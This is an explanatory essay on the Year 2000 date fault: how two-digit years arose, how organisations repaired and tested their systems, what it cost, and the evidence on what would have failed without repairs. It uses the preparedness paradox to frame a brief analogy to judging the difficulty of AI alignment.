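# The Year 2000 computer problem, the preparedness paradox, and judging how hard AI alignment was

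## What was the Year 2000 problem, and what is the preparedness paradox?

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in software that stored years as two digits. Such software could not handle dates from 2000 onward because it treated the year 00 as 1900. During the 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding, repairing, replacing and testing the affected systems. When clocks passed from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000, little went wrong. People have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been small all along.

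### The date fault

Storing years as two digits was at first a sensible way to save space. Businesses kept records on punched cards that held 80 characters, one per column, and leaving out the century freed two columns for every date. The first computers used the same format, and the price of memory gave programmers another reason to keep it. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the cost of memory in an early-1960s IBM machine at about a dollar a byte; by the late 1990s a dollar bought a million bytes. Few programmers expected their code to stay in use long enough for the missing century to matter. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and never imagined that they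 would last more than a few years. The programs stayed in use through many updates, and newer software had to exchange data with them, so the two-digit format spread.

The fault shows up in simple subtraction. To work out a person's age, a program takes the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1950, the sum in 1999 is

99 − 50 = 49,

which is correct. A year later it becomes

00 − 50 = −50.

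In 2000, a program that drops the minus sign will return an age of 50, which is right only for someone born in 1950. Someone born in 1960 comes out as 60 instead of 40. Loan interest and the shelf life of a medicine depend on the same kind of subtraction. The Senate committee gave the example of July 1998 to July 2005, a span of seven years that a faulty program could compute as 93.

Programs also go wrong when they check which of two dates is later. Since 00 is less than 99, everything in 2000 seems to come before everything in 1999. A bank card that expires in 00 looks a century out of date, and a file sorted by date puts its newest records first. Thomas lists several related faults that repair teams had to look for at the same time. Some programmers knew that century years are usually not leap years but had forgotten the exception for years divisible by 400, so their software had no 29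 February 2000. Others had used 99 to mark the last record in a file. The clock chips in many personal computers updated only two digits of the year, and some of these machines would restart in 2000 with a date in 1980.

What happened next depended on the program. Very often nothing happened, because the device had no calendar. As an article in The New York Review of Books explained in September 1999, video recorders did not track the date, and the chips in cars mostly counted miles or hours of running. A program that did use the date might keep running and produce wrong data. A bill dated 1900 is easy to spot, but a slightly wrong balance can sit in a database for months and corrupt other figures. The program might also halt because it received a negative number where it could only use a positive one. Nobody could say in advance how often each of these would happen, least of all for embedded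 systems, the small computers built into equipment such as lifts, medical devices and factory controllers. The same article put the number of chips in the world at about 50 billion and cited estimates that 1 to 2 per cent of devices had calendar functions that might malfunction.

Software often fails, but Thomas argues that the Year 2000 fault was different because it could make many systems fail at once. Ordinary failures are mostly independent, so a backup can take over, repair staff have one job to do, and suppliers and customers are still working. But the date change reaches every system on the same day. A backup of the same design has the same fault, and repair staff may have fifty jobs at once. Computers also rely on data from one another. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer who became the best-known person warning about the problem, told Columbia Engineering that changing the dates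 in one bank program meant changing the programs that supplied its inputs, and then the programs that supplied those.

Many systems processed future dates and had to handle the year 2000 early, so failures would not all come at once. Airline reservation systems worked 330 days ahead, and card issuers and colleges had to handle "00" dates years in advance. The economist John Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls that the consultancy Gartner expected about 30 per cent of failures to come before 2000. Events in 1999 therefore gave a partial preview, which reassured people on both sides of the later argument. Thomas, who had run Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, told Columbia Engineering that he grew confident because failures had not surged, though he still filled his baths with water.

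### From alarm to rollover

Early warnings had almost no effect. According to a timeline in Time, they began in 1960, when the computer scientist Robert Bemer and 47 colleagues started lobbying for four-digit years. De Jager's 1993 article in the trade magazine *Computerworld*, "Doomsday 2000", got more attention, but the people who controlled budgets were slow to notice the problem. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, which Thomas cites, 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

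In July 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged President Clinton to appoint a Y2K commission, and British government and industry bodies launched a campaign called Taskforce 2000. By 1997 most audit firms had written to clients saying they could not approve accounts without proof that critical systems would work. Thomas credits these letters with a rush of activity, some of it useless. For example, some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock. In early 1998 Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, under John Koskinen, and in April the Senate set up its special committee. As the work advanced, the share of Americans expecting major problems fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent in the year to December 1999, according to Gallup.

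By then, forecasts ranged from a nuisance to the end of civilisation. Charles Simonyi, a leading programmer at Microsoft, told The New York Review of Books that his concern was zero on a ten-point scale. The brokerage Merrill Lynch thought the main financial risk was panic. The Senate Special Committee wrote in February 1999 that it expected some disruptions, possibly significant ones, and had no data pointing to national collapse, but could not predict what would happen. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession. Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a recession like that of the 1970s oil shocks at 70 per cent, and later at 60. Gary North, a Texan with a large following on the internet, expected every national government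 in the West to fall. The gloomier forecasters got more coverage, so the public heard a skewed sample of forecasts.

These people were predicting different things. Simonyi and Merrill Lynch were predicting what would happen after the repairs, and a forecast of little trouble then is compatible with grave danger if nobody had made them. Koskinen, the clearest case, took a flight on New Year's Eve to show his confidence, but told Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, that he would have stayed on the ground if nobody had done anything. Quiggin belonged to a small group whom others called the Pollyannas, and they made the much bolder prediction that Y2K would be a non-event even for the schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little or nothing. Their forecast is the closest to one about the untreated case, meaning what would have happened without the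 preventive effort.

UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reports that less than twelve hours after midnight reached the US mainland, federal officials knew of only minor faults, quickly repaired, and were already taking questions about whether the predictions had been overblown. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), counted hundreds of computer problems but no serious disruption. The committee added that the full extent of the problems would probably never be known, because neither companies nor countries had any incentive to report their failures.

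Opinions divided almost at once over whether the work had been necessary. Koskinen told UPI that systems in telecommunications and finance would not have functioned without it, and the Senate Special Committee judged the effort justified and the spending, about $100 billion in the United States, necessary. The committee based that judgement mainly on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, before the rollover. But Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the worldwide spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. In a passage that The Canberra Times quotes, he blamed gross overestimates of the danger and a hasty dismissal of "fix on failure", the policy of repairing a system only if it breaks.

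The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In his later retrospective, Quiggin accepts that large organisations with date-critical systems had real bugs and that their programmers fixed them. He objects to extending the same treatment to everybody else, down to checks on microwave ovens. Hardly anyone in this debate is neutral, since Koskinen and Thomas ran parts of the effort and Quiggin had put his prediction on record in 1999. The public now remembers little trouble. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over how much disruption Y2K had caused, 52 per cent said none at all and 4 per cent said major disruption.

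### The preparedness paradox

Defenders of the repair work often attribute that public memory to the preparedness paradox, the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept the harm small. In a standard example, levees keep a floodplain dry for years, and residents come to think the land is safe and build on it.

The preparedness paradox is easy to confuse with a self-defeating prophecy, which is a forecast that sets off the actions that stop it from coming true. Before the date, an article in The New York Review of Books observed that if January passed quietly, Yardeni could say that he and the other alarmists had saved the world by frightening companies into making repairs. A self-defeating prophecy is about why the disaster didn't happen, while the preparedness paradox is about how people judge the danger afterwards. Either can occur without the other. Engineers may build a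 levee as routine, without anyone having predicted a flood, and residents may still underestimate the flood risk. Or a warning may prevent a disaster, and everyone may thank the person who gave it.

The prevention paradox is a different idea, though writers on the COVID-19 pandemic often used the name for the preparedness paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described it in 1981. Most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose that 1,000 people each run a 10 per cent risk and 100,000 people each run a 1 per cent risk. The first group will have about 100 cases and the second about 1,000. A measure that covers everybody can therefore prevent far more illness than one aimed at the high-risk few, even though it does very little for any one person. Unlike the preparedness paradox, this does not involve a mistake in hindsight.

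By definition, the preparedness paradox covers only cases in which preparation did reduce the harm. Calling Y2K an example therefore assumes that it would have been much worse without preparation, which Quiggin disputes. If he is right about small businesses and microwave ovens, people who now think the danger there was small are correct, and there is no paradox to explain. The label might also fit some systems, such as a bank's ledgers, but not others, such as a school's fax machine. Calling Y2K a "hoax" makes the opposite assumption, that preparation made little difference. As Uenuma notes, doomsayers and naysayers can both claim that the outcome proved them right, so either view has to rest on other evidence.

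### Three senses of difficulty

Part of the trouble is that "how serious was it?" and "how hard was it?" combine three questions: how much harm the problem could cause if left alone, how much effort is needed to fix it, and whether the effort made was enough. A loose bolt on a fairground ride could do terrible harm, because a car may come off the track, but one mechanic with a spanner can fix it in five minutes. Whether the mechanic tightened the bolt enough to hold is a separate question. Knowing one of these answers tells us little about the other two, since a dangerous fault may be easy to fix and a great deal of work may still fall short.

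The idea behind the Y2K repair was simple, but the effort was large because the dates were scattered through millions of programs. Koskinen and Quiggin could agree that the work on critical systems was adequate. They disagree about how much harm the problem would have caused if left alone, and about how much of the work had to be done in advance.

The same ambiguity affects artificial intelligence. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. A smooth AI transition would mean that very capable AI arrives without AI systems causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. If that happens after years of safety work, some people will say the work averted a disaster, and others will say alignment was never very hard. Y2K is a finished case for examining how much a quiet outcome can settle that disagreement.

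## How was it repaired, and what made the repair cheap or dear?

The amount of work needed to fix the scattered dates depended partly on organisations' own choices, and for about thirty years many of those choices increased it.

### Choices that enlarged the problem

American standards bodies helped turn a space-saving habit into the normal way to write a date. FIPS PUB 4, a federal standard of 1968, specified six consecutive digits for a date, two of them for the year. ANSI X3.30-1971, a national standard for exchanging dates between computer systems, let users shorten the year where the missing digits were implied. Both came with qualifications, as the historian Zachary Loeb explains in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026). FIPS PUB 4, for example, permitted a four-digit year when the data covered more than one century. That exception should have applied to much data from the start, since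 a pension office in 1968 had members born in the 1890s, but most programmers followed the general rule of six digits.

Robert Bemer, who had been lobbying for four-digit years since 1960, responded to these standards in a 1971 article in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*. Loeb calls it the first published warning about Y2K, though a mild one that advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 Bemer wrote more specifically that programs without the first two digits might fail in 2000 because the year would be ambiguous. Time's *The History And The Hype* offers two reasons why people later listened to Peter de Jager when they had not listened to Bemer: the date was closer by then, and de Jager talked about a world without water or power.

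Some organisations kept buying software with the fault after their own staff had pointed it out. In *The Millennium Bug*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) describes a bank where he worked on security in 1986. The bank was rebuilding its customer accounts on an American software package, with thousands of small changes to suit local practice. Anderson's manager noticed that the package used two-digit years. It would start to fail 180 days before the end of 1999, first on 180-day deposits, then on 90-day deposits, and at the rollover on ordinary current accounts. Installation would take until 1990, so the bank would get at most four years' use before it had to start removing the system. Senior managers replied that the board had approved the strategy and no change was possible. Anderson's manager resigned in February 1987.

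The bank eventually had to spend a fortune, in Anderson's words. A later version of the package could handle 2000, but the bank had to remove most of its own changes to the old version before it could install the new one, and this made the repair expensive. This is one insider's memory of an office dispute, though Anderson had little reason to exaggerate the danger, since the article's subtitle was "Reasons not to Panic".

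According to the trade journalist Gary Flood, the drug company Abbott Laboratories first stopped adding to the problem, by requiring its programmers to use four-digit years from May 1990, and then turned to its existing code.

### A repair project from start to finish

Large repair projects mostly went through the same stages of inventory, assessment, repair, testing and return to service. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Department of Commerce, gives the example of the American railway Union Pacific. The company had 7,000 programs, totalling 12 million lines, in COBOL, a common language for business software. It expected the conversion to take 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year.

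For the inventory, staff listed every program, data file and device that the organisation used, which was harder than it sounds. A repair team normally needs a program's source code, the readable text that programmers write and another program translates into the version the machine runs. Interviews for *The Year 2000 Problem* (Smith, Müller and Tilley, 1997), a guide from the Software Engineering Institute, found that some organisations could not access up to 20 per cent of their source code. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British company, and none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Their programmers had often made corrections in private copies, without documentation, and then left for better-paid jobs. The inventory also had to include equipment, and one oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore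 platforms. The guide allowed three to six months for the inventory alone.

In the assessment, the team worked out where each system handled dates and how much an error there would matter. A single application could contain 40 or 50 date formats, and generations of programmers had named and stored dates differently, so no automatic search would find them all without raising many false alarms. Managers tended to underestimate the number of faulty lines. Smith and colleagues interviewed someone who had offered organisations a free analysis of a million lines of their code. Every time, the number of faulty lines was several orders of magnitude above the chief information officer's estimate. The interviewee probably had a service to sell, but the direction of the error is believable because few executives had ever read the code.

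Managers also used the assessment for triage. They converted the systems that the business could not do without and let unimportant ones fail if money or time ran short. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems but counted only about 1,700 as critical. According to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), 35 per cent needed fixing and 18 per cent needed major work. The effort cost about £150 million and employed 1,350 staff at its peak.

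Repair teams then changed the code. A British standard of January 1997 required that no date interrupt the system, that calculations work the same way before and after the rollover, and that 2000 count as a leap year. It also required a century for every date, but the software could either store the century or work it out by an unambiguous rule. Working it out allowed a much cheaper kind of repair.

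Testing could take up to half of the total cost, according to some of the estimates Brown and Campbell collected, because a change to one part of a program often breaks another. CFO's *Testing the Code* cites Gartner, which estimated that a typical project found and corrected 1,000 to 1,500 errors in every 100,000 lines and left 10 to 100 behind. At that rate, a company with ten million lines would have entered 2000 with 1,000 to 10,000 errors still in its software. Some companies therefore paid for a further round of independent checks on the repaired code.

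Finally, the team put the repaired system back into service, along with the systems that exchanged data with it. Most companies aimed to finish by December 1998, a year early. Late in 1999 many stopped installing new software to avoid disturbing systems they had already tested. US federal agencies left themselves less time. In May 1997 only 21 per cent of their critical systems were ready. By mid-December 1999 they had finished 6,167 out of 6,175, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), and had written contingency plans in case the repairs failed.

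### Expansion, windowing and replacement

Date expansion means rewriting every two-digit year with four digits, in both programs and stored data. Thomas considers it the best repair because it leaves no date ambiguous and makes the software easier to maintain. But a longer date changes the layout of every record that contains it. A company has to convert its files and alter all the programs that read them, and any supplier or customer who exchanges those files has to make matching changes.

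Windowing leaves the data alone. The program keeps its two-digit years and infers the century from a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20, the rule is

year = 2000 + YY, if YY is less than 20;

year = 1900 + YY, if YY is 20 or more.

The program now reads "00" as 2000 and "50" as 1950, so in 2000 it gives someone born in 1950 the correct age of 50. It reads "19" as 2019. But it reads "20" as 1920, and on 1 January 2020 the same person's age becomes

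1920 − 1950 = −30.

The repair itself therefore expires in 2020.

Windowing was attractive because programmers had to change so little code. ADTmag's *Y2K The cost of test* (2001) gives a rough breakdown of 1,000 lines of COBOL. About 500 are instructions, and the rest include data descriptions, which windowing does not change. About 30 of the instructions involve dates, and only about three need changing. Each change could add 8 to 30 new lines that then needed testing.

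A window also covers only 100 years. With a cut-off of 20, a program running in 2000 reads the birth year 1915, stored as "15", as 2015 and computes an age of −15. Lowering the cut-off to 10 would fix that, but the repair would then expire in 2010. The best cut-off depends on the data, so organisations had reason to choose different ones. The Senate Special Committee warned in its final report that this could cause errors when they exchanged dates. For example, if a lender with a cut-off of 50 sends the details of a loan ending in 2030 to a program with a cut-off of 20, the program will read "30" as 1930 and treat the loan as seventy years overdue.

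Some programmers used a sliding window, which moves forward with the current date and so never expires. But old records can change meaning. If the window runs from 1920 to 2019 in one year and from 1921 to 2020 in the next, a stored "20" that meant 1920 now means 2020.

Many companies preferred to replace whole systems. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this, and Thomas points out that it was also their most profitable work. Most customers added new features, so projects ran late. Because the deadline was fixed, companies then cut testing short, and Thomas says the resulting failures were rarely reported as Y2K problems.

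The crudest method was to set the computer's clock back to an earlier year. The Senate committee thought most fixes outside the United States were of this kind, but admitted it had struggled to get reliable information about other countries. Clock changes and windows only postponed the problem, and the committee told organisations to follow them with permanent repairs. An organisation that used a window without a later repair was betting, as programmers had in the 1960s, that someone would replace the software before it failed.

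### When the windows ran out

Some of those bets seem to have failed in January 2020. New Scientist attributed several faults to windowing, in a report that *The Pull of the Present* (2020) reproduces in part. Thousands of cash registers from the Polish manufacturer Novitus could not print receipts. The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight on 1 January, and its developers released a fix within a day.

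The report's third example was Splunk, a program that companies use to search their computers' records. Its customers included 92 of the 100 largest American companies. In a notice to users, *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, the company explained that the software recognised two-digit years only up to 19. From 2020 it would attach wrong dates to incoming data, and users could correct them only by patching the software and loading the data again. The cause was a search pattern that accepted a two-digit year only if it began with 9, 0 or 1. Splunk's repair added 2 to the list, so the corrected pattern accepts such years only up to 29. The pattern is effectively a window, but nothing in the notice connects it to a repair from the 1990s, and programmers can make the same mistake afresh.

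New York's parking meters are a more doubtful case. They stopped taking cards at the start of 2020, and the city had to update 14,000 of them by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?*, while drivers paid with coins or an app. City officials said the payment software had been set to end on 1 January 2020 and the manufacturer had never changed the date. That could be an ordinary expiry date, and the security company Sophos, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all*, doubted that it was related to the Y2K type of fault.

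The known failures of 2020 were minor, but others may not have come to light, and other cut-off years are still ahead. Thomas says nobody knows how many systems have a date window that has not yet expired.

### The price of a line of code

Consultants usually priced repairs by the line, counting every line in a program whether or not it needed changing. Thomas says that in 1996 estimates for business software ran from $1 to $2 a line, and that people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Gartner used $1.10, while simulations by QSM, a company that models the cost of software projects, averaged $1.09 and ranged from $0.36 to $3.19. The research organisation MITRE estimated $1.02 to $1.39 a line for the US Department of Defense's logistics systems, but up to $8.52 for its radar systems.

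Very little of this money paid for changing dates. If a repair costs $1 for every line in a program and only three lines in 1,000 need changing, each changed line costs more than $300. Brown and Campbell explain that most of the money went on searching for errors and testing the corrections. Software could take over these repetitive jobs, and specialist companies were soon selling tools that scanned programs for two-digit years. According to Thomas, these tools became so accurate that the price never reached $4 a line and instead fell to a few cents.

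Other sources support the claim that repairs became cheaper better than they support Thomas's figure of a few cents. The Office of Management and Budget credited automated tools with speeding up the work. The Senate committee thought that countries that started late had benefited from American tools and experience, and Young, in *Reflection on Y2K*, observed that even companies that started late usually met the deadline. Thomas gives no source for the few cents. AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust* also mentions repairs for pennies, but only as a claim made by the tools' developers.

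Arithmetic suggests that the low price of five cents a line cannot have applied to most of the spending. At $1.10 a line, Gartner's 1997 forecast of $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide implies between 270 and 550 billion lines of code. At five cents a line, the same code would have cost between $14 billion and $27 billion, far below any estimate of world spending. Either programmers had repaired most of the code before prices fell, or the five cents covered only the automated part of the work and excluded equipment, data and much of the testing.

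Even a smaller fall in price would make it harder to say how much effort the problem needed. Someone who judged the difficulty of Y2K by the price of a repair would have called it much harder in 1996 than in 1999, although the fault in the code was the same. Companies that started late could buy repairs cheaply only because earlier customers had paid for the tools and those customers' programmers had worked out how to use them. If everybody had waited until 1999, there would have been fewer tools and a severe shortage of programmers, and the forecast of $4 might have been too low.

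Waiting could also make a repair more expensive, as Anderson's bank found. So the effort needed depended on when an organisation began and on what others had already done. The first organisations paid to invent tools that latecomers could use, and for mistakes that nobody had to repeat.

### What the world spent

Nobody added up the actual bills. The best-known totals come from a handful of forecasts and estimates, and they cover different things.

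| Spending covered | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| World | $300–600 billion | Gartner, in a forecast from 1997 |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation, a market research company |
| World | $500 billion | A journalist at Newsweek |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States | About $100 billion | Brown and Campbell, for 1995 to 2001 |
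| US federal government | $8.38 billion | Office of Management and Budget, for the fiscal years 1996 to 2000 |

Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but adds that the figure is "not well evidenced". The Senate committee also found the cost estimates poorly supported, since organisations had never agreed on how to count the cost and many simply multiplied their lines of code by a dollar. Flood thought such formulas too simple, because a company like Abbott could often avoid changing each date separately. Estimates of the amount of code differed too. Time reported that 1.2 trillion lines needed checking, at least twice the number implied by Gartner's forecast. It also found cost estimates for the United States alone ranging from $50 billion to $600 billion. The usual figure for Australia is A$12 billion.

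The American total of $100 billion seems more certain than it is because so many people have repeated it. The Senate committee took it from the Department of Commerce. In the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* (2019), Loeb attributed it to "most estimates", although Gartner and International Data Corporation had both estimated more. Brown and Campbell called their methods conservative, and part of their total was still a forecast because they published in November 1999. The federal figure, which the Senate committee rounded up to $8.5 billion, is the most reliable because agencies reported their costs every quarter under a common definition.

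That definition excluded upgrades and replacements that would have happened anyway. The wider totals have no such exclusion, and there was a lot of this spending. British government departments used Y2K to bring forward the replacement of old equipment, and the US Postal Service completely renovated its information systems. The Senate committee noted that a large share of Y2K spending came out of existing computer budgets.

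Suppose a company spends $10 million in 1998 on a system it would otherwise have bought in 2001. It may record the whole $10 million as a Y2K cost, but the main extra cost of buying early is three years' interest, or about $1.6 million at 5 per cent. Brown and Campbell thought some of the $100 billion was early investment of this kind, but they did not estimate how much.

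## What would have failed without the repairs?

The quiet rollover came after the repairs, so it cannot show what they prevented. Unrepaired systems are better evidence, including those that engineers tested with the clocks set forward to 2000 and those that reached 2000 with a fault engineers had missed.

People who believe that the repairs averted a disaster often treat three claims as one: that date faults were common, that the faults would have stopped important services, and that the stoppages would have spread between organisations. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the next. All the tills in a supermarket may print the year 1900 on receipts while the shop keeps selling food. If the tills do stop, the shop may close for a day without harming its suppliers.

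### Turning the clock forward

In a clock-forward test, engineers set a system's clock to the end of 1999 and watch what happens at midnight. If they have not yet repaired the system, they see directly how it behaves without repairs and need not guess how many faults it contains or how much each one matters. But the test changes the date for only one system. Its suppliers, its customers and the people who might repair it are all still working normally, so the test can reveal faults and stoppages but not a cascade, in which one organisation's failure brings down the next.

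Chrysler tried this in mid-1997 at Sterling Heights, a car assembly plant. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also failed, and the company's chairman, Robert Eaton, said afterwards that it could not have paid its workers. Thomas takes the story from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body under the United Nations that helped countries share information. In those remarks, Eaton did not mention any trouble with the machines that build the cars. On a working day in January 2000, managers could have forced the doors and recorded hours on paper, so the plant would probably have lost some production, but not much.

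In mid-1998, officials at a Swedish nuclear utility reportedly moved the clocks to 1 January 2000, expecting business as usual, but the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. This would be a clear case of a date fault stopping an important service, but Thomas names neither the plant nor the utility and cites only somebody else's web page. Even if the story is true, a reactor should shut down when its computers fail, so the story is evidence of lost electricity, not of a nuclear accident.

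The evidence is better for the Rapier, a British anti-aircraft missile. The Times reported in December 1998, in an article Thomas cites, that the Ministry of Defence had admitted the missile would have failed to retaliate against an attack. The fault was in the field equipment that activates the missiles. It is unclear whether the ministry found the fault by setting a clock forward or by reading the code, but nobody could have worked around it by hand.

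Everyday use of payment cards worked something like a test with the clock set forward, because a card issued in 1997 could expire in 2000. Visa found that about 10 per cent of the terminals that took its cards could not handle an expiry date of "00". In January 1997 it estimated that 1.3 million outlets were affected worldwide, about 40,000 of them in Britain. Visa asked its member banks to temporarily stop issuing cards with that expiry date, and then prepared to fine them every month until their terminals worked. This is unusually good evidence that faults were common, because it covers a whole network of equipment that people relied on every day.

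Most of the famous tests are single cases, and tests that found nothing didn't make the news. At the Millennium Dome in London, for example, engineers set the clock to five minutes before midnight, and so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. Thomas heard this from the head of the project. It is good evidence that the Dome's systems had many faults, but it doesn't show what those faults would have done.

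The food company Kraft tested a whole population of devices. It checked 832 programmable controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, and found that 10 per cent of them used dates in some way. The Cooperation Center's account continues: "Of these 83, 4% had date-related problems functioning in 2000." Taken literally, that means

4% of 83 ≈ 3 controllers.

But the 10 per cent was a share of all 832, and the 4 per cent may have been one too:

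4% of 832 ≈ 33 controllers.

The wording favours the literal reading, that three controllers, or about one in 250, were faulty. On the other reading, one in 25 was faulty, and the fault was very common among controllers that used dates. Even three faulty controllers could matter, because Kraft had to stop any process it could not monitor and destroy food that might be undercooked.

Estimates for embedded systems in general varied even more. Action 2000, a British government agency, reported in 1998 that around 5 per cent of them failed compliance tests, rising to typically 15 per cent in factories and 50 to 80 per cent for more sophisticated equipment. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem recorded forecasts from late 1998 and early 1999 that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 then suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per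 cent. If the world had 50 billion chips, the expected number of failures fell from at least a billion to half a million.

Some of this variation comes from counting different things. One machine may contain many chips, only one of which keeps a calendar, and a device can fail a compliance test merely by displaying the wrong year. But the Senate committee compared chips with chips, and the forecast still fell by a factor of at least 2,000. The worst fears about embedded systems had therefore lost most of their support before the rollover, for reasons unrelated to its quiet outcome.

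Tests also turned up faults that had little to do with two-digit years. Over 18 months the US Department of Defense found almost as many leap-year faults as rollover faults, according to *Y2K: Looking Ahead, Looking Back*. People often cite one leap-year error as an example of Y2K. On 31 December 1996 the control software at an aluminium smelter subtracted the number of days already counted from 366, got zero where it needed a positive number, and shut the plant down. The same thing would have happened at the end of a leap year in any century, but it shows that one bad subtraction could stop a factory and damage its equipment.

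### The Cambridge audit

Chrysler, Visa and Kraft were very large companies. The best evidence on smaller organisations comes from Anderson, who sat on the committee that prepared Cambridge University for the rollover. The university's hundred-plus departments and institutes and about thirty colleges mostly ran their own affairs. Some treated patients or operated particle accelerators, and the colleges worked much like hotels.

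In July 1998, before the departments had reported on their systems, Anderson gave their representatives a forecast for the country:

- 5 per cent for serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system;
- 15 per cent for lesser disruption, such as the failure of local utilities in some areas;
- 60 per cent for indirect harm from business failures abroad;
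- 20 per cent for no measurable damage to the economy.

Anderson meant the 5 per cent only as an order of magnitude and thought the whole forecast fairly typical of engineers working on the problem. In 1996 the same worry had been one reason Anderson bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well. Britain got roughly the outcome that Anderson had given a 20 per cent chance. Outcomes with that probability are common, so this does not make the forecast a bad one. Anderson was also allowing for the repairs that people were already making, so it was not a forecast of what would have happened without them.

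The departments then listed their systems, marked the critical ones, and either tested them or asked the suppliers about them. Their reports arrived in early 1999. Most systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the rest into five categories.

| Result | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The clock would need resetting by hand after the rollover | Mostly personal computers, also pH meters and surveying instruments | Reset the date in January |
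| The users thought the failure would not matter | A heart recorder that would put the wrong date on its tape | Ignore the date or wind the clock back |
| The failure would inconvenience only the owners | Instruments that researchers had built themselves | Leave it to the researchers |
| The system would have failed without a software patch | All the affected major equipment, such as NMR scanners | Use the manufacturer's patch |
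| The system would fail and no patch existed | Several scintillation counters, which measure radiation, two door-access systems and three intruder alarms | Replace it |

Anderson looked most closely at the systems that had no patch. The counters were the most expensive to replace, and the university also upgraded its security cameras. None of these systems would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had noticed the fault until January. For example, if an electronic door system had failed, someone could have fitted an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

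The central accounting system caused more concern. The university had planned to replace it, but the project ran late, so staff patched the old one. Several departments were left with faulty systems that they had expected the new one to make unnecessary. They could run two copies of the old software, one for orders up to mid-December and one for January onwards. As a last resort they could write cheques by hand, and Anderson's laboratory needed only 200 to 300 a month.

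Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing. Most of the effort was wasted, much of it on letters to suppliers whose lawyers replied with empty assurances. If anything, the departments' returns exaggerated the problem. One department asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom, and some wanted to replace computers that other departments planned only to reset.

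This conclusion deserves a lot of weight because Anderson published it on 11 December 1999, so it can't be hindsight. But "doing nothing" here means that Cambridge did nothing while everybody else carried on with their repairs. Anderson set aside the equipment that manufacturers had patched anyway, and acknowledged that the university still depended on outside supplies of electricity and industrial gases. If the makers of the scanners had done nothing either, some of the university's most expensive equipment would have failed. So the audit is good evidence that one customer could have skipped the work, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had made any repairs.

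The university is a reasonable stand-in for small and medium-sized organisations, since it contained clinics, workshops, offices and the equivalent of thirty hotels. It is a poor stand-in for a bank or a stock exchange, which cannot trade at all without certain central systems. Anderson also pointed out that the university could close if January was chaotic, sending its students home and teaching the term later, as it had done during outbreaks of plague. His remaining worries in December 1999 were mainly about large organisations, and he had heard a rumour that at least one British clearing bank was misleading itself about its readiness. The audit therefore supports Quiggin's view of small businesses but does not settle the argument about big ones.

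### What failed anyway

Some systems still had faults when 2000 arrived. In late December 1999, card terminals that HSBC had supplied to British shops began to reject valid cards. The terminals, made by the electronics company Racal, looked four working days ahead when they processed a sale, so they had to handle dates in 2000 before the new year. Shopkeepers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. Joel Willemssen (2000) reported in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, testimony for the audit office of the US Congress, that the problem affected about 5 per cent of the terminals that British banks supplied. The banks had largely solved it by the morning of 30 December. The terminals had this fault even though they were new and Visa had threatened to fine banks for a similar one nearly three years earlier, but the disruption lasted only days.

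A repair caused the most serious known Year 2000 failure in the US government. At midnight Greenwich time, a ground station stopped processing data from reconnaissance satellites. The satellites kept sending data, but nobody could read it. At the *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 4 January, the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, explained that engineers had been able to test the repair only in segments because the system ran continuously. At the *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 13 January, the department's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, added that one section of the repair did not work with another. Staff had a manual backup running within hours at about 50 per cent of normal capacity, and they raised it to about 90 per cent over the next two days.

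Accounts of the outage's severity differ. Thomas lists a complete loss of processing for two and a half hours, followed by several days with very little data from five satellites. Bacon rejected press accounts of a long outage and called the effect insignificant, but the system was secret, so outsiders could not check his claim. The department had repaired 2,101 critical systems, and Hamre counted this as the only significant failure among them.

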